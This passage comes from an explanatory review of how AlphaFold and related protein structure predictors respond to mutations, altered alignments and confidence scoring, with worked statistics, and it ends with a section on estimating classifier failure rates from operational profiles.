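A reader of the preprint by Feldman and colleagues asked whether AlphaFold's training set contained both folds of these proteins. It probably could have, because the 15 proteins come from a collection published in 2018, three years before the training cutoff. If so, AlphaFold was trained on the alternative folds and still did not predict them.

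*AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026) studied 46 pairs of measured structures in which a region with nearly the same sequence has two different folds. AlphaFold 3's two predictions for that region differed by only 2.0 Å on average, compared with 9 to 10 Å for regions chosen at random. The predictions were on average 7.4 Å from the measured structures. AlphaFold 3 was only slightly less confident in these regions, with an average pLDDT of 77 compared with 82 elsewhere.

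Part of this failure is unavoidable for a program that receives only the sequence and returns one structure. When acidity or a binding partner makes a protein switch structures, its sequence stays the same, so the program cannot be right in both conditions. Switches caused by mutations are a fairer test because the mutation appears in the program's input.

### Destroying a binding site

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Molecules that bind this way are called ligands, and programs that predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together are called co-folding models. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether four of these models (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) would still place a ligand in a pocket that could no longer hold it.

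Masters and colleagues first tested CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier. They changed all eleven residues that touch the ATP to glycine, which removes the side chains that hold the ATP in place. They then tried phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky rings, and finally residues as unlike the originals as possible in size and polarity. In a separate test, they changed the ligand instead of the protein, adding methyl groups one at a time to glucose bound to another enzyme. This makes the glucose bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds.

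Unlike Feldman and colleagues, they checked what effect the mutations should have. They used a physical simulation that moves the ligand in and out of the pocket and estimates how often it stays bound.

| Change | Bound in the simulation | Predicted position of the ligand |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2, unchanged | 61% | In the pocket for all four models |
| Eleven residues to glycine | 42% | Still in the pocket for all four |
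| Eleven residues to phenylalanine | 0% | Fully in the pocket for RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1; shifted, but still drawn to it, for the others |
| Eleven residues to dissimilar ones | 0% | Still in the pocket for all four |
| Glucose, unchanged | 91% | In the pocket for all four |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 81% | Moved out by Chai-1; hardly changed by the others |
| Glucose with three or more | 0% | Moved out by Chai-1; gradually moved out by AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom; slowest to move for Boltz-1 |

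The simulation is only approximate, and has ATP outside the unchanged pocket 39% of the time, but the fall to zero is clear. Several predictions for the crowded pockets also had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

In the simulation with glycine, the ATP is bound less often than before, but still 42% of the time, so the models that left it in place were not clearly wrong. The simulation also shows that with one methyl group, the glucose usually stays bound, so Chai-1 moved it too early. Masters and colleagues nevertheless credit Chai-1 with responding "in the expected way".

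The training data included the CDK2 complex, so the study also tested MEK1, an enzyme with an inhibitor that none of the models had been trained on. Three of the models again barely moved the ligand after each set of mutations. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had not placed it correctly even before the mutations.

They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. Among those with a confidence score above 80, it placed the ligand within 2 Å of its measured position in 78% of cases before the mutations and in 42% to 52% after them. The mutations therefore shifted roughly a third to a half of the correctly placed ligands out of position. The reported simulations don't cover these complexes, so the share that should have moved is unknown. Co-folding models also have to place the ligand somewhere, and they were trained on complexes in which it was bound, so a user can't tell from the predicted position whether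 a molecule binds at all.

### Where the mutations lose their effect

The first group of layers in AlphaFold 3 processes the MSA. A second group, the Pairformer, then processes a table with 128 numbers for every pair of residues. The data pass through these layers ten times before the last part of the network turns the table into a structure. Feldman and Skolnick recorded the table at four points for 400 single chains and compared each original protein's table with those of its mutants by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions.

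Even heavy mutation barely changed the table before the Pairformer. After the Pairformer, the table changed along with the final structure. The cosine distance stayed modest until 40% of the residues were replaced, reached about 0.73 by 70%, and had a correlation of −0.95 with the TM-score. The stability therefore arises before the network computes any coordinates. The high correlation is unsurprising, because the network builds the structure from this table.

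Without an MSA, AlphaFold 3's predicted structures had already collapsed when 10% of the residues were replaced, whereas with an MSA they still had a TM-score of about 0.70 at 40%. But its predictions without an MSA were already poor for the unmutated proteins. Their average TM-score against the laboratory structures was 0.54, compared with 0.94 with an MSA. The collapse therefore doesn't mean that AlphaFold 3 predicts the effects of mutations better without an MSA.

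The network needs surprisingly few related sequences. When Feldman and Skolnick gave it five relatives, each sharing 30% to 60% of its sequence with the target, the predictions had an average TM-score of 0.88 against those made with the full MSA. With ten relatives, the average was 0.92. Ten near-copies of the target hardly helped, probably because they don't show which residues can change and which must stay the same.

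This would explain why a new database search for each mutant made so little difference. A sequence with 40% of its residues replaced is still 60% identical to the original, so the search can find some of the original's distant relatives, and a handful of them is enough to restore the old fold.

### An alignment for a different protein

In *Synthetic sequence alignments as programmable probes of learned conformational landscapes*, Gut, Kleinschmidt and Lemmin (2026) gave AlphaFold 2 a target sequence and an MSA that corresponded to different folds. They used ProteinMPNN, a network that designs sequences to fit a given structure, to generate 128 sequences for one protein's fold, then supplied these as the MSA for a different protein of the same length. If AlphaFold 2 relied only on the MSA, it would predict the first protein's fold.

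Given a false MSA, AlphaFold 2 predicted the wrong fold for about half of a varied set of 30 proteins, with a TM-score above 0.6 to that fold. For the other half, it predicted partly folded structures. Twelve small proteins that fold unusually fast mostly kept their own structures in the predictions, and AlphaFold 2 could also predict these structures fairly well with no MSA. pLDDT stayed high whether or not AlphaFold 2 followed the false MSA.

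Gut and colleagues then tested six resistant proteins, each with three MSAs that had worked on other proteins. None of these MSAs imposed its fold. Resistance therefore seems to depend mainly on the target sequence, although the researchers found no feature that predicts which proteins will resist.

A similar method got AlphaFold to predict the second structure of many fold-switching proteins. With an MSA designed for each structure, the predictions matched 150 of 174 measured folds. This shows that the network can produce many alternative folds when the MSA favors them, but not that it can discover an unknown fold, because the designed MSAs already contain information about the target structure.

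Feldman and Skolnick report the seemingly opposite result that giving AlphaFold 3 an MSA of sequences from unrelated proteins had no more effect than giving it no MSA. The results probably differ because the designed sequences all correspond to the same fold, while sequences taken from many proteins have no common pattern. The two studies also used different versions of AlphaFold, and nobody has run both tests on the same version.

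### Memory, training data and the MSA

One explanation for the invariance is that AlphaFold recalls structures from its training data. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues argue this for fold-switching proteins in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024). Feldman and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 was more confident about a single chain if an older structure resembled it, with a correlation of 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in confidence. Sequence identity to the same older structure had almost no correlation with confidence.

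The novel proteins were as stable under mutation as the similar ones, which makes it unlikely that the network looks up close relatives. It could still be recalling general folds, because Feldman and colleagues defined novelty by sequence, and a protein with a new sequence can have a known fold. Masters and colleagues found no link between the number of training examples and how strongly AlphaFold 3 responded to mutations, which is also hard to explain by simple recall.

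In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) argues that AlphaFold 2 has learned more than a catalogue of structures. Mehta gradually weakened and blurred the network's parameters, and the predicted structure of ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, unfolded in the order that folding experiments had established. The method did not recover the second fold of KaiB, a fold-switching protein. The study covered only three proteins, so its evidence is suggestive at best.

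A second explanation is that the training structures come almost entirely from stable natural proteins, so the network has had little chance to learn which sequences fail to fold. Feldman and colleagues propose adding destabilised mutants to the training data. There will be no direct evidence for this explanation until someone trains the same network with and without those mutants.

The evidence is strongest for the third explanation, that the MSA outweighs the target sequence. Predictions are no longer stable when the MSA is removed, a false MSA can produce the wrong fold, and ESMFold, which doesn't use an MSA, is more sensitive to replacements. Mehta also found that larger MSAs made AlphaFold 2's output less sensitive to changes in its parameters. The fast-folding proteins show that the target sequence still matters, though how much seems to vary between proteins. The explanations are compatible,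 since the MSA could identify a protein's family and the network could then predict a fold for it that it learned in training.

### What natural proteins tolerate

One defense of AlphaFold is that evolution has replaced far more than 40% of the residues in many protein families without changing the fold. Jha and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that natural proteins sharing half their sequence differ in structure by only about 1 Å. By that rule, a nearly unchanged prediction would be correct for a natural relative with 60% identity. The programs were built to predict natural proteins, and ignoring small differences between relatives helps them do it.

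Feldman and colleagues answer that natural selection removed the harmful variants, whereas they chose their mutations to be harmful. This is a good reply for their mutants, but it doesn't refute the defence for ordinary use. They agree that AlphaFold 3 is remarkably accurate for stable natural proteins.

Another defence of an unchanged prediction is that a mutation can make a protein spend more time unfolded without changing its folded shape. The prediction would then be correct even though the protein hardly works. This defence could apply to many unchanged predictions after one or two mutations, but it is weak when 40% of the residues are unsuitable, because there may be no folded shape left to predict.

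AlphaFold 2 does respond to mutations, but in small ways that barely change the TM-score. *AI-predicted protein deformation encodes energy landscape perturbation* (2023) measured the local strain, or stretching and squeezing, between the predicted structures of proteins and their mutants. This strain correlated with measured changes in stability almost as well as the best dedicated predictors did. lDDT, which scores local distances, also fell faster than the TM-score in the AlphaFold 3 experiments. A predicted structure can therefore contain useful information about a mutation's effect even when the fold is unchanged.

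Brenda Rubenstein of Brown University, whose team has used these programs successfully on difficult proteins, told Chemistry World that she "wouldn't bet too staunchly against machine learning models in general". The danger is greater in protein design, where software repeatedly changes a sequence and uses a predictor to check whether it still folds. This check is of little use if the predictor returns the same structure for good and bad sequences.

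### Why earlier tests found extreme sensitivity

Five mild amino acid replacements seemed to severely disrupt AlphaFold 2's predictions, while AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original fold after dozens of harmful ones. The tests differed in nearly every respect.

| | Jha and colleagues | Alkhouri and colleagues | Feldman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | RoseTTAFold | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold |
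| Proteins | 10 | 111, including 25 with at least a quarter of their residues at pLDDT below 50 | 200 with laboratory structures |
| Mutations | Mild, found by search | Up to five, mild, random | 5% to 70% of residues, harmful |
| Result reported | Worst found | Worst of 20 | Averages, and share keeping the fold |
| Main score | RMSD | RMSD and GDT-TS | TM-score |
| Repeat predictions of the unchanged protein | None reported | None reported | None reported, but the same random seed throughout |

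The choice of score could explain much of the contrast. When a protein with two equal domains bends at the hinge between them, one domain can still be superimposed exactly, and that half of the residues alone gives a TM-score of 0.5. Feldman and colleagues would count this fold as preserved however far the other domain moved. But the RMSD could be tens of ångströms, which Alkhouri and colleagues would count as a severe failure.

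The GDT-TS averaged about 56% over all 20 AlphaFold 2 mutants per protein. The TM-score is often similar or somewhat higher, so the typical mutant would probably also have passed the 0.5 threshold. This is an inference, because nobody has published TM-scores for those mutants.

The proteins also differed. Proteins with experimentally determined structures have to be rigid enough to measure, while the earlier set included many long sequences with flexible regions, which affect RMSD far more than the TM-score.

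The lack of repeat predictions weakens the case for extreme sensitivity, because random variation between predictions can exaggerate the difference between a mutant and the original. The case for invariance is unaffected, since this variation can't create false invariance.

The newer version of AlphaFold may be more stable, but that probably doesn't fully explain the contrast, because the early letter already described AlphaFold 2 as insensitive. The treatment of the MSA doesn't explain it either, because AlphaFold 3 stayed stable when Feldman and colleagues rebuilt the alignment for each mutant.

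A network can also be insensitive to most mutations and very sensitive to a few. Clore, Thole and colleagues (2026), in *Looking inside AlphaFold's black box*, found that AlphaFold's choice between two folds sometimes reduces to a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each residue. *Explaining how mutations affect AlphaFold predictions* reports that a few positions strongly affect the choice. Changing other positions matters less, regardless of how important experiments show them to be. A study of the fold-switching protein RfaH, *Computational and experimental assessment of key interdomain residues*, cites earlier work in which well-chosen mutations switched AlphaFold 2's predictions for a few proteins from one fold to another.

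Suppose five positions in a chain of 100 determine the fold. Five random replacements miss all of them 77% of the time, while a directed search can target them. This could help explain why searches such as that of Yuan and colleagues did more damage than random mutation. It doesn't explain the large average changes that Alkhouri and colleagues found with random mutants. It also doesn't fit easily with the stability at 40% replacement, because 40 random replacements would miss all five positions only 7% of the time.

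Most likely, the earlier tests exaggerated AlphaFold's sensitivity to mutations through their scores, their choice of proteins and their lack of repeat predictions, and the overall fold it predicts really does stay the same. A direct test would run both sets of mutants through both versions of AlphaFold, repeat each prediction several times and report all the scores, but nobody has published one.

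### Scoring changes against real changes

A robustness measure for mutations should compare the mutant's predicted structure with its real structure, as the error-region definition does for classifiers, because the distance a prediction moves can't alone show whether the model responded correctly. It should also report how often the prediction changes correctly when the real fold changes, and how often it changes when the real fold does not.

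A single accuracy figure would not distinguish missed switches from false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 mutants switch to another fold. A program that never changes its answer is right for 90 mutants but misses all ten switches. One that changes its answer for every mutant may catch all ten, but it also raises 90 false alarms. ESMFold's greater sensitivity therefore does not prove that its predictions are more accurate, as Feldman and colleagues acknowledge. Mutants that unfold should be counted separately, because the correct output for them is low confidence and any definite structure is wrong.

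Such a measure needs laboratory data on mutants, which are scarce. Felbinger, Carillo and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Predictions of Mutation-Induced Fold Switching*, have begun to supply them for two folds, one that binds antibodies and one that binds albumin. They mutated three key positions and used nuclear magnetic resonance to measure how much of each mutant took on either fold, a mixture of the two or no fold at all. Some programs based on AlphaFold 2 predicted the effects correctly at individual positions, but their success varied by position. So at least some of these programs can predict a real change of fold, though not yet reliably, and the evidence comes from a single protein system.

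## Checking predictions against laboratory structures

If a program predicts the same structure for a protein and its mutant, a laboratory structure of the mutant is needed to tell whether the program was right, because comparing the two predictions only shows that they agree. Feldman and colleagues also compared their predictions for mutants with laboratory structures of the unmutated proteins and found a similar invariance, but this comparison doesn't show how the mutations affected the real proteins.

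Laboratories have measured the structures of few mutants that switch folds. But the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, holds measured structures for thousands of mutants that differ from a natural protein by one amino acid. Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026) used these structures in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* to test whether AlphaFold 3 predicts the small shifts that single mutations cause.

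### Separating a mutation from repeat variation

Two crystal structures of the same protein are never quite identical, because proteins are flexible and crystals differ. A mutant's crystal structure will therefore differ from the natural protein's even if the mutation had no effect. To measure how much structures of the same protein vary, Liu and colleagues used only natural proteins with at least five crystal structures. Their dataset has 6,967 pairs of natural and single-mutant sequences, with 27,200 structures of natural proteins and 16,176 of mutants. It excludes complexes of different proteins and proteins bound to DNA or RNA.

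Their measure, local deformation, looks only at a residue's immediate neighbours. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance from residue $i$ to neighbour $j$ in one structure, $d'_{ij}$ is the same distance in another, and there are $N$ neighbours, then

$$D_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \left(d_{ij}-d'_{ij}\right)^2}.$$

If one of four neighbours moves 1 Å further away and the other three distances stay the same, the local deformation is 0.5 Å. Like lDDT, this measure hardly changes when a hinge between two domains bends.

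Liu and colleagues average the deformation over all pairs of one natural and one mutant structure, then divide it by the average over all pairs of natural structures:

$$\tilde D_i = \frac{\bar D_i^{\,\text{mutant}}}{\bar D_i^{\,\text{repeat}}}.$$

Suppose the mutant deformation at some residue is 0.6 Å. If the natural structures differ from one another by 0.5 Å there, the ratio of the deformation to that difference is 1.2, which is little evidence that the mutation had an effect. If they differ by only 0.1 Å, the ratio is 6, and the mutation has almost certainly changed the structure there.

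A second score, $Z$, is the mutant deformation minus the repeat variation, all divided by the standard deviation of the repeat variation. If that standard deviation is 0.1 Å in the first case and 0.05 Å in the second, $Z$ is 1 in the first and 10 in the second. Liu and colleagues use $Z$ to pick out the mutations with large effects.

Most mutations changed the structure little. At the mutated residue, the ratio was close to 1 for a substantial share of the mutants and much higher for a few, with an average of about 2. The average fell by about 30% within three residues along the chain and was only slightly above 1 beyond 12 to 15 Å. A program that always returned the natural structure would therefore be nearly right for many single mutants. It would be wrong mainly on the few mutants whose structure does change, which are often the ones a user wants to know about.

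### AlphaFold 3 against the measured changes

Liu and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 on every mutant with up to 20 random seeds and kept the highest-ranked structure from each seed. They compared these predictions with the natural protein's crystal structures, using the same measure and divisor. The table gives the correlations at the mutated residue, calculated on logarithms. "Large changes" are those with $Z$ above 5.

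| Compared with the measured deformation | All mutants | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted deformation, undivided | 0.75 | Much lower |
| Repeat variation alone, undivided | About as high | Slightly lower |
| Predicted deformation, both divided by repeat variation | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Measured change in exposure to water, both divided by repeat variation | 0.6 | About the same |

AlphaFold 3's correlation of 0.75 in the first row is about what one could get from the variation among natural crystals alone, as the second row shows, because flexible parts of a protein differ more between any two structures. Dividing by repeat variation removes most of this effect, and the correlation falls to 0.55.

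The 0.55 correlation is slightly inflated because both ratios have the same divisor and therefore rise together wherever repeat variation is low. Suppose the predicted deformation, the measured deformation and the repeat variation all correlate with one another at 0.75 and have the same spread. The two ratios would then correlate at about 0.13 even if the predictions contained no information about the mutation beyond the repeat variation. The shared divisor therefore probably explains only a small part of the 0.55, and AlphaFold 3 responds to single mutations to some extent.

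The prediction model responds poorly to the mutations that matter most. In a potassium channel with one aspartate changed to asparagine, the mutant and natural crystal structures differ near the mutation by far more than repeat measurements vary, but the predicted mutant is about as close to the natural structures as they are to one another. Some of the fall in correlation from 0.55 to 0.2 is statistical, because selecting only large changes narrows the range of values, which lowers most correlations. But the errors also grew with the size of the change. The last row of the table also suggests that the narrower range is not the full explanation. Exposure to water, meaning how much of a residue's surface water can reach, tracked the deformation as well in the selected mutants as in the full set. It can't be used for prediction because calculating it requires the mutant's structure, but it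 suggests that the large changes are real and not noise in the crystals.

The test may work against AlphaFold 3 because it measures the predicted change from the natural protein's crystal structure, not from AlphaFold 3's prediction for the natural sequence. If the program misplaces a loop by 1 Å in both the natural protein and the mutant, the test counts that error as a predicted effect of the mutation. Predicting the natural sequences too would have helped separate such errors from the predicted effects of mutations, but Liu and colleagues report predictions only for the mutants.

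Boltz-2, a similar program from another group, gave about the same results. AlphaFold 3's correlation fell from 0.55 to about 0.35 further from the mutation, so the size of the change affected accuracy more than the distance did.

Mutants that no longer fold are missing from all these figures, because they don't form crystals. The mutated residues also tend to lie in exposed, flexible parts of the protein. The study therefore can't show whether AlphaFold 3 is wrong when it predicts the same fold after dozens of harmful replacements.

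### Mutants outside the training data

AlphaFold 3 may have learned the structures of many of these mutants during training. To check, Liu and colleagues selected 181 mutants that were deposited after 12 January 2023, which they give as the cutoff for its training and validation data, and that had no exact sequence match in those data.

The methods section of their paper calls the results for the 181 "consistent" with the full dataset, but the appendix reports that the correlation was substantially lower throughout, fell faster as the changes grew, and became negative for the largest ones. The two descriptions agree only that accuracy declines for larger changes. The discussion section agrees with the appendix's detailed comparison and concludes that the full dataset probably overstates how well AlphaFold 3 handles new mutants.

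The negative values for the largest changes may not mean much with so few mutants, though the error bars of the two groups did not overlap. A single-letter difference from every training sequence was enough for a mutant to pass the filter, so AlphaFold 3's training data could still have included the natural protein. This makes the result more telling, because the program had probably learned the starting structure and only needed to predict the effect of one replacement.

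Liu and colleagues suggest using pairs of natural and mutant structures to train programs, so that the programs learn the difference directly. Such pairs make up a small share of the archive, which may be why current programs' predictions stay close to the natural form.

### What AlphaFold 2 picks up

An earlier study, *AlphaFold2 can predict single-mutation effects* (McBride, Polev and colleagues, 2022), reached a more favourable conclusion about AlphaFold 2. It compared 3,901 crystal structures with AlphaFold 2's predictions for the same sequences, using pairs of proteins that differed by up to three mutations. It measured effective strain, which divides the shift of each neighbour within 13 Å of a residue by that neighbour's distance from the residue, then averages the results. A neighbour 10 Å away that shifts by 0.2 Å contributes a value of 0.02.

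Two crystal structures of the same protein differed by an average strain of 0.018, much more than the 0.005 between two predictions. Averaging over many predictions lowered the strain between predictions to 0.001. For small mutation effects, variation between crystal structures therefore limits the comparison more than the program's randomness does.

One example is the bacterial protein H-NOX with an alanine changed to glycine. The crystal structures of the natural protein and the mutant differ by an RMSD of 1.6 Å, while the predicted structures differ by 0.3 Å. In both the crystal and predicted pairs, the strain is greatest at the mutated residue and fades with distance. If the crystal structures are accurate, AlphaFold 2 predicted the location of the change correctly but greatly underestimated its size.

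This helps to explain why the two studies seem to conflict. McBride and colleagues found better agreement for mutations with large effects, while Liu and colleagues found worse. McBride and colleagues' result comes from comparing residues within one protein, where a large effect produces a clear peak that the prediction can match. Liu and colleagues' result comes from comparing mutants with one another, which tests whether larger real changes get larger predicted ones. A program can do well on the first test and badly on the second. When McBride and colleagues did compare across proteins, the correlation at the mutated site was about 0.4 by Liu and colleagues' account, no better than the 0.55 for AlphaFold 3.

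McBride and colleagues could not test new structures either, because only 211 of their 17,813 pairs had all their structures deposited after AlphaFold 2's training cutoff, and 153 of those were of a single enzyme, bovine trypsin. They therefore also compared predictions with laboratory measurements of what proteins do. Across 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, the predicted strain at the residue attached to the light-emitting part had a correlation of −0.93 with blue brightness, so variants predicted to deform more there tended to be dimmer. Strain correlated less strongly with the activity and folding of an enzyme, and RMSD showed no consistent correlation.

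The fluorescence result is good evidence that the small deformations AlphaFold 2 predicts contain real information, since its training data can't have included structures of most of these variants. But a variant's dimmer light doesn't show that its predicted shape is right, and the variants are all combinations of the same 13 mutations.

### Does confidence reveal the errors?

Most users have no laboratory structure to compare with, so they rely on the model's own confidence score, pLDDT. AlphaFold learned to estimate this score from measured structures, as *Fold or flop* describes. The estimate is informative for natural proteins. Its correlation with the measured lDDT is about 0.76 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.77 for a newer program, *SimpleFold* (2025). *CONFIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.9 between pLDDT and accuracy for rigid proteins, which are easier to predict.

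Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, translated pLDDT into distances by superimposing AlphaFold 2's predictions on recent crystal structures.

| pLDDT of the residue | Share of residues | Median error | Share more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
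| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two different crystals of the same protein | – | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Low confidence is a reliable warning, because three-quarters of the residues with a pLDDT below 70 are badly misplaced. High confidence is less reassuring, because so many residues score above 90 that they include about two-thirds of all the badly misplaced ones, as multiplying the second column by the fourth shows. The proportions would differ for a less favourable sample, such as AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins, where only 36% of residues score above 90.

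pLDDT was not designed to detect some of these errors, such as a correctly shaped domain at the wrong angle. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly bent each prediction towards the crystal structure, the errors shrank at every confidence level.

To check whether the crystal structures themselves were wrong, Terwilliger and colleagues compared both the published structures and the predictions with electron density maps, the experimental images from which crystallographers build their structures. They calculated the maps without using the published structures. The published structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, and the predictions had an average of 0.56. At least 7% of the side-chain predictions made with moderate or high confidence were incompatible with the maps, against 2% when they compared two crystals of the same protein.

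### Confidence after a mutation

pLDDT does much worse as a warning that AlphaFold has missed the effect of a mutation. When Liu and colleagues kept only predictions with a pLDDT of at least 90, the correlation for large changes did not improve, and it fell faster than before as the changes grew. *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability* (2023) compared the change in pLDDT after a mutation with measured changes in stability and fluorescence and found very weak correlations or none. McBride and colleagues found that average pLDDT could not separate the 40 of 147 designed sequences that folded in the laboratory from the rest.

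AlphaFold was trained almost entirely on proteins that fold, so a mutant can receive a high score because its predicted structure would be accurate for the natural protein.

Ranking predictions by confidence can even hide a network's response to a mutation. *Computational and experimental assessment of key interdomain residues* reports 4,800 AlphaFold 2 predictions for the fold-switching protein RfaH and 11 single mutants. For several mutants, some predictions showed part of the switching region in its altered form, but the top-ranked prediction never did. One of these mutants, L142A, was strongly activated in bacteria, as expected if the mutation favours the switch. So was I129A, which had not stood out in the predictions. The laboratory test measured activity, not structure, so it supports the lower-ranked predictions only indirectly.

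### Choosing among five candidates

Feldman and colleagues also tested how well AlphaFold 2 and 3 rank the five candidate structures they generate for each protein. The team used the 100 novel proteins from their mutation study, half of them single chains and half complexes. They compared every candidate with the laboratory structure, using the TM-score for overall structure and DockQ for contacts between chains. DockQ also runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.23 or more is considered acceptable.

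| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate candidate ranked first | At most 35% | About 25% |
| Average TM-score lost by a wrong choice | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Average DockQ lost by a wrong choice | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Correlation of confidence with accuracy, single chains | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Correlation of confidence with accuracy, complexes | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Choosing one of five at random would succeed 20% of the time. In a test of 100 proteins, random choice would score 25% or better about one time in eight, so AlphaFold 3's ranking may be no better than chance. AlphaFold 2's best result is clearly above chance.

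Choosing the wrong candidate usually lowers accuracy very little, because the five candidates tend to be nearly the same. A failure to rank near-identical structures is therefore weak evidence about whether confidence can be used to detect a serious error. The exceptions matter more, because in the worst cases a wrong choice lowered the TM-score by 0.17 and DockQ by over 0.40, enough to turn a good model of a contact into an unacceptable one.

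The correlations in the last two rows are the better test of whether low confidence signals a bad prediction. Low confidence is a fairly good warning for complexes, but for single chains, confidence accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy with AlphaFold 2 and a third with AlphaFold 3.

Picking the right candidate is a bigger problem when the candidates differ more. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* found that generating more candidates raised the chance that at least one was good, but that identifying the best one remained a bottleneck. Some groups therefore also compare the candidates with one another. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* describes a system that combines AlphaFold's confidence scores with separate quality estimates, including each candidate's average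 similarity to the others.

### Confidence and familiar structures

Feldman and colleagues argue that AlphaFold 3's confidence reflects the availability of similar training structures more than the quality of the prediction. Their evidence is the correlation between confidence and a protein's similarity to the closest older structure, which was 0.39 for all single chains and 0.51 for the novel ones alone. The correlation was weaker for complexes, at 0.27, and too weak to distinguish from zero for complexes with related sequences in the training data.

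Confidence does correlate with familiarity, but this does not show that the confidence is misplaced. If AlphaFold 3 predicts familiar shapes more accurately, its confidence should be higher for them. The antibody study found that accuracy dropped considerably for complexes unlike any in the training data. Evidence against the confidence score would be that, among predictions with the same high score, those for familiar-looking proteins were wrong more often than those for unfamiliar ones. Feldman and colleagues don't report that comparison, and their correlations of confidence with accuracy, 0.59 and 0.72, are higher than those with familiarity.

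### Confidence or perturbation as a warning

A robustness measure might help detect errors that confidence scores don't reveal. Jha and colleagues proposed theirs for this purpose, based on a correlation of 0.917 between how much a prediction changed under attack and its true error. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.44 to 0.83 for AlphaFold's and *SimpleFold*'s confidence on ordinary sets of proteins, because it comes from eight RoseTTAFold predictions whose errors ranged from 0.9 to 37 Å. Such a wide range makes a high correlation much easier to get.

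Perturbation tests and pLDDT should also miss different errors. A perturbation test can't detect a wrong structure if the network keeps predicting it after the input changes, and AlphaFold 3's invariance under heavy mutation suggests that this can happen even when the changes are large. pLDDT can miss a wrong arrangement of domains, which a perturbation might expose by making the domains move in the predicted structure.

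A simpler alternative is to repeat the prediction without changing the sequence, but the evidence for this is mixed. McBride and colleagues recommend using the spread among repeat predictions, rather than pLDDT, to judge how flexible a region is. For antibodies, however, *ABodyBuilder3* reports that a trained pLDDT tracked the true error better than the spread among predictions from four separately trained models. pLDDT also requires no extra computation, while a mutation test needs a new prediction for every mutant and several more of the unchanged protein.

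None of these studies compares all three warning signs on the same proteins. Such a comparison would use structures measured after the training cutoff to test whether the change under mild mutation predicts the true error better than pLDDT and the spread across repeated runs do.

The same question applies to mutants, and Liu and colleagues already have part of the data to answer it, with up to 20 predictions and a measured structure for each mutant. They checked that the average spread between predictions did not depend on the number of seeds, but they don't report whether the mutants with the widest spread were the ones AlphaFold 3 got wrong.

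## From measured robustness to a failure rate in use

How often a model will fail depends partly on the operational profile, the mix of inputs the model receives in use. A warning about one prediction doesn't show this failure rate, and most robustness measures leave out the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to calculate a classifier's reliability from local robustness tests. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate the model's error rate in each cell, weight it by how often inputs fall in that cell during use, and add up the results.

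### Weighting errors by use

If $w_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the model misclassifies a random input from that cell, the failure rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i.$$

The cell's error rate is one minus its probabilistic robustness, where robustness is measured against the true label. The classifier that always outputs "dog" therefore has an error rate of 1 in every cell of truck pictures.

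Suppose a network classifies traffic signs and its inputs fall into three cells, for daylight, rain and snow. (Real cells are far smaller.) The network stays the same all year, but more of its inputs fall into the snow cell in winter.

| Condition | Error rate | Share of inputs in autumn | Contribution | Share of inputs in winter | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.001 | 70% | 0.0007 | 50% | 0.0005 |
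| Rain | 0.01 | 25% | 0.0025 | 25% | 0.0025 |
| Snow | 0.2 | 5% | 0.0100 | 25% | 0.0500 |
| Total | | | 0.0132 | | 0.0530 |

The failure rate rises from 1.3% to 5.3%, although the network is as robust in each condition as before. An unweighted average over the three conditions gives 7.0% in both seasons, which is too high for both. A tester who has kept the separate error rates can calculate the winter figure from a weather forecast, without testing the network again.

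Both the weights and the error rates are estimates, so the total is uncertain too. Zhao and colleagues treat all the estimates as independent, which gives the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) = \sum_i \left[\lambda_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_i) + w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\lambda_i) + \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(\lambda_i)\right]$$

and the upper confidence bound

$$\lambda + z\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)},$$

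where $z$ is 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

Suppose the tester estimated each error rate from 1,000 random inputs and knows each autumn share with a standard error of one percentage point. The standard deviation of the total is then 0.0024, and the upper bound is 0.018. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often it snows. Unlimited testing in all three conditions would lower the bound only to 0.017, so the tester would do better to collect weather records.

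The shares can't be fully independent, because they have to add up to 100%. Zhao and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is hard to justify, but they keep it because it makes the mathematics manageable.

### One true label per cell

To measure a cell's error rate, a tester needs to know the correct answer for every input in it. Zhao and colleagues rely on minimum class separation, the assumption that inputs of different classes always lie at least some distance apart. A small enough cell can therefore contain only one class, so one labelled example gives the correct answer for the whole cell.

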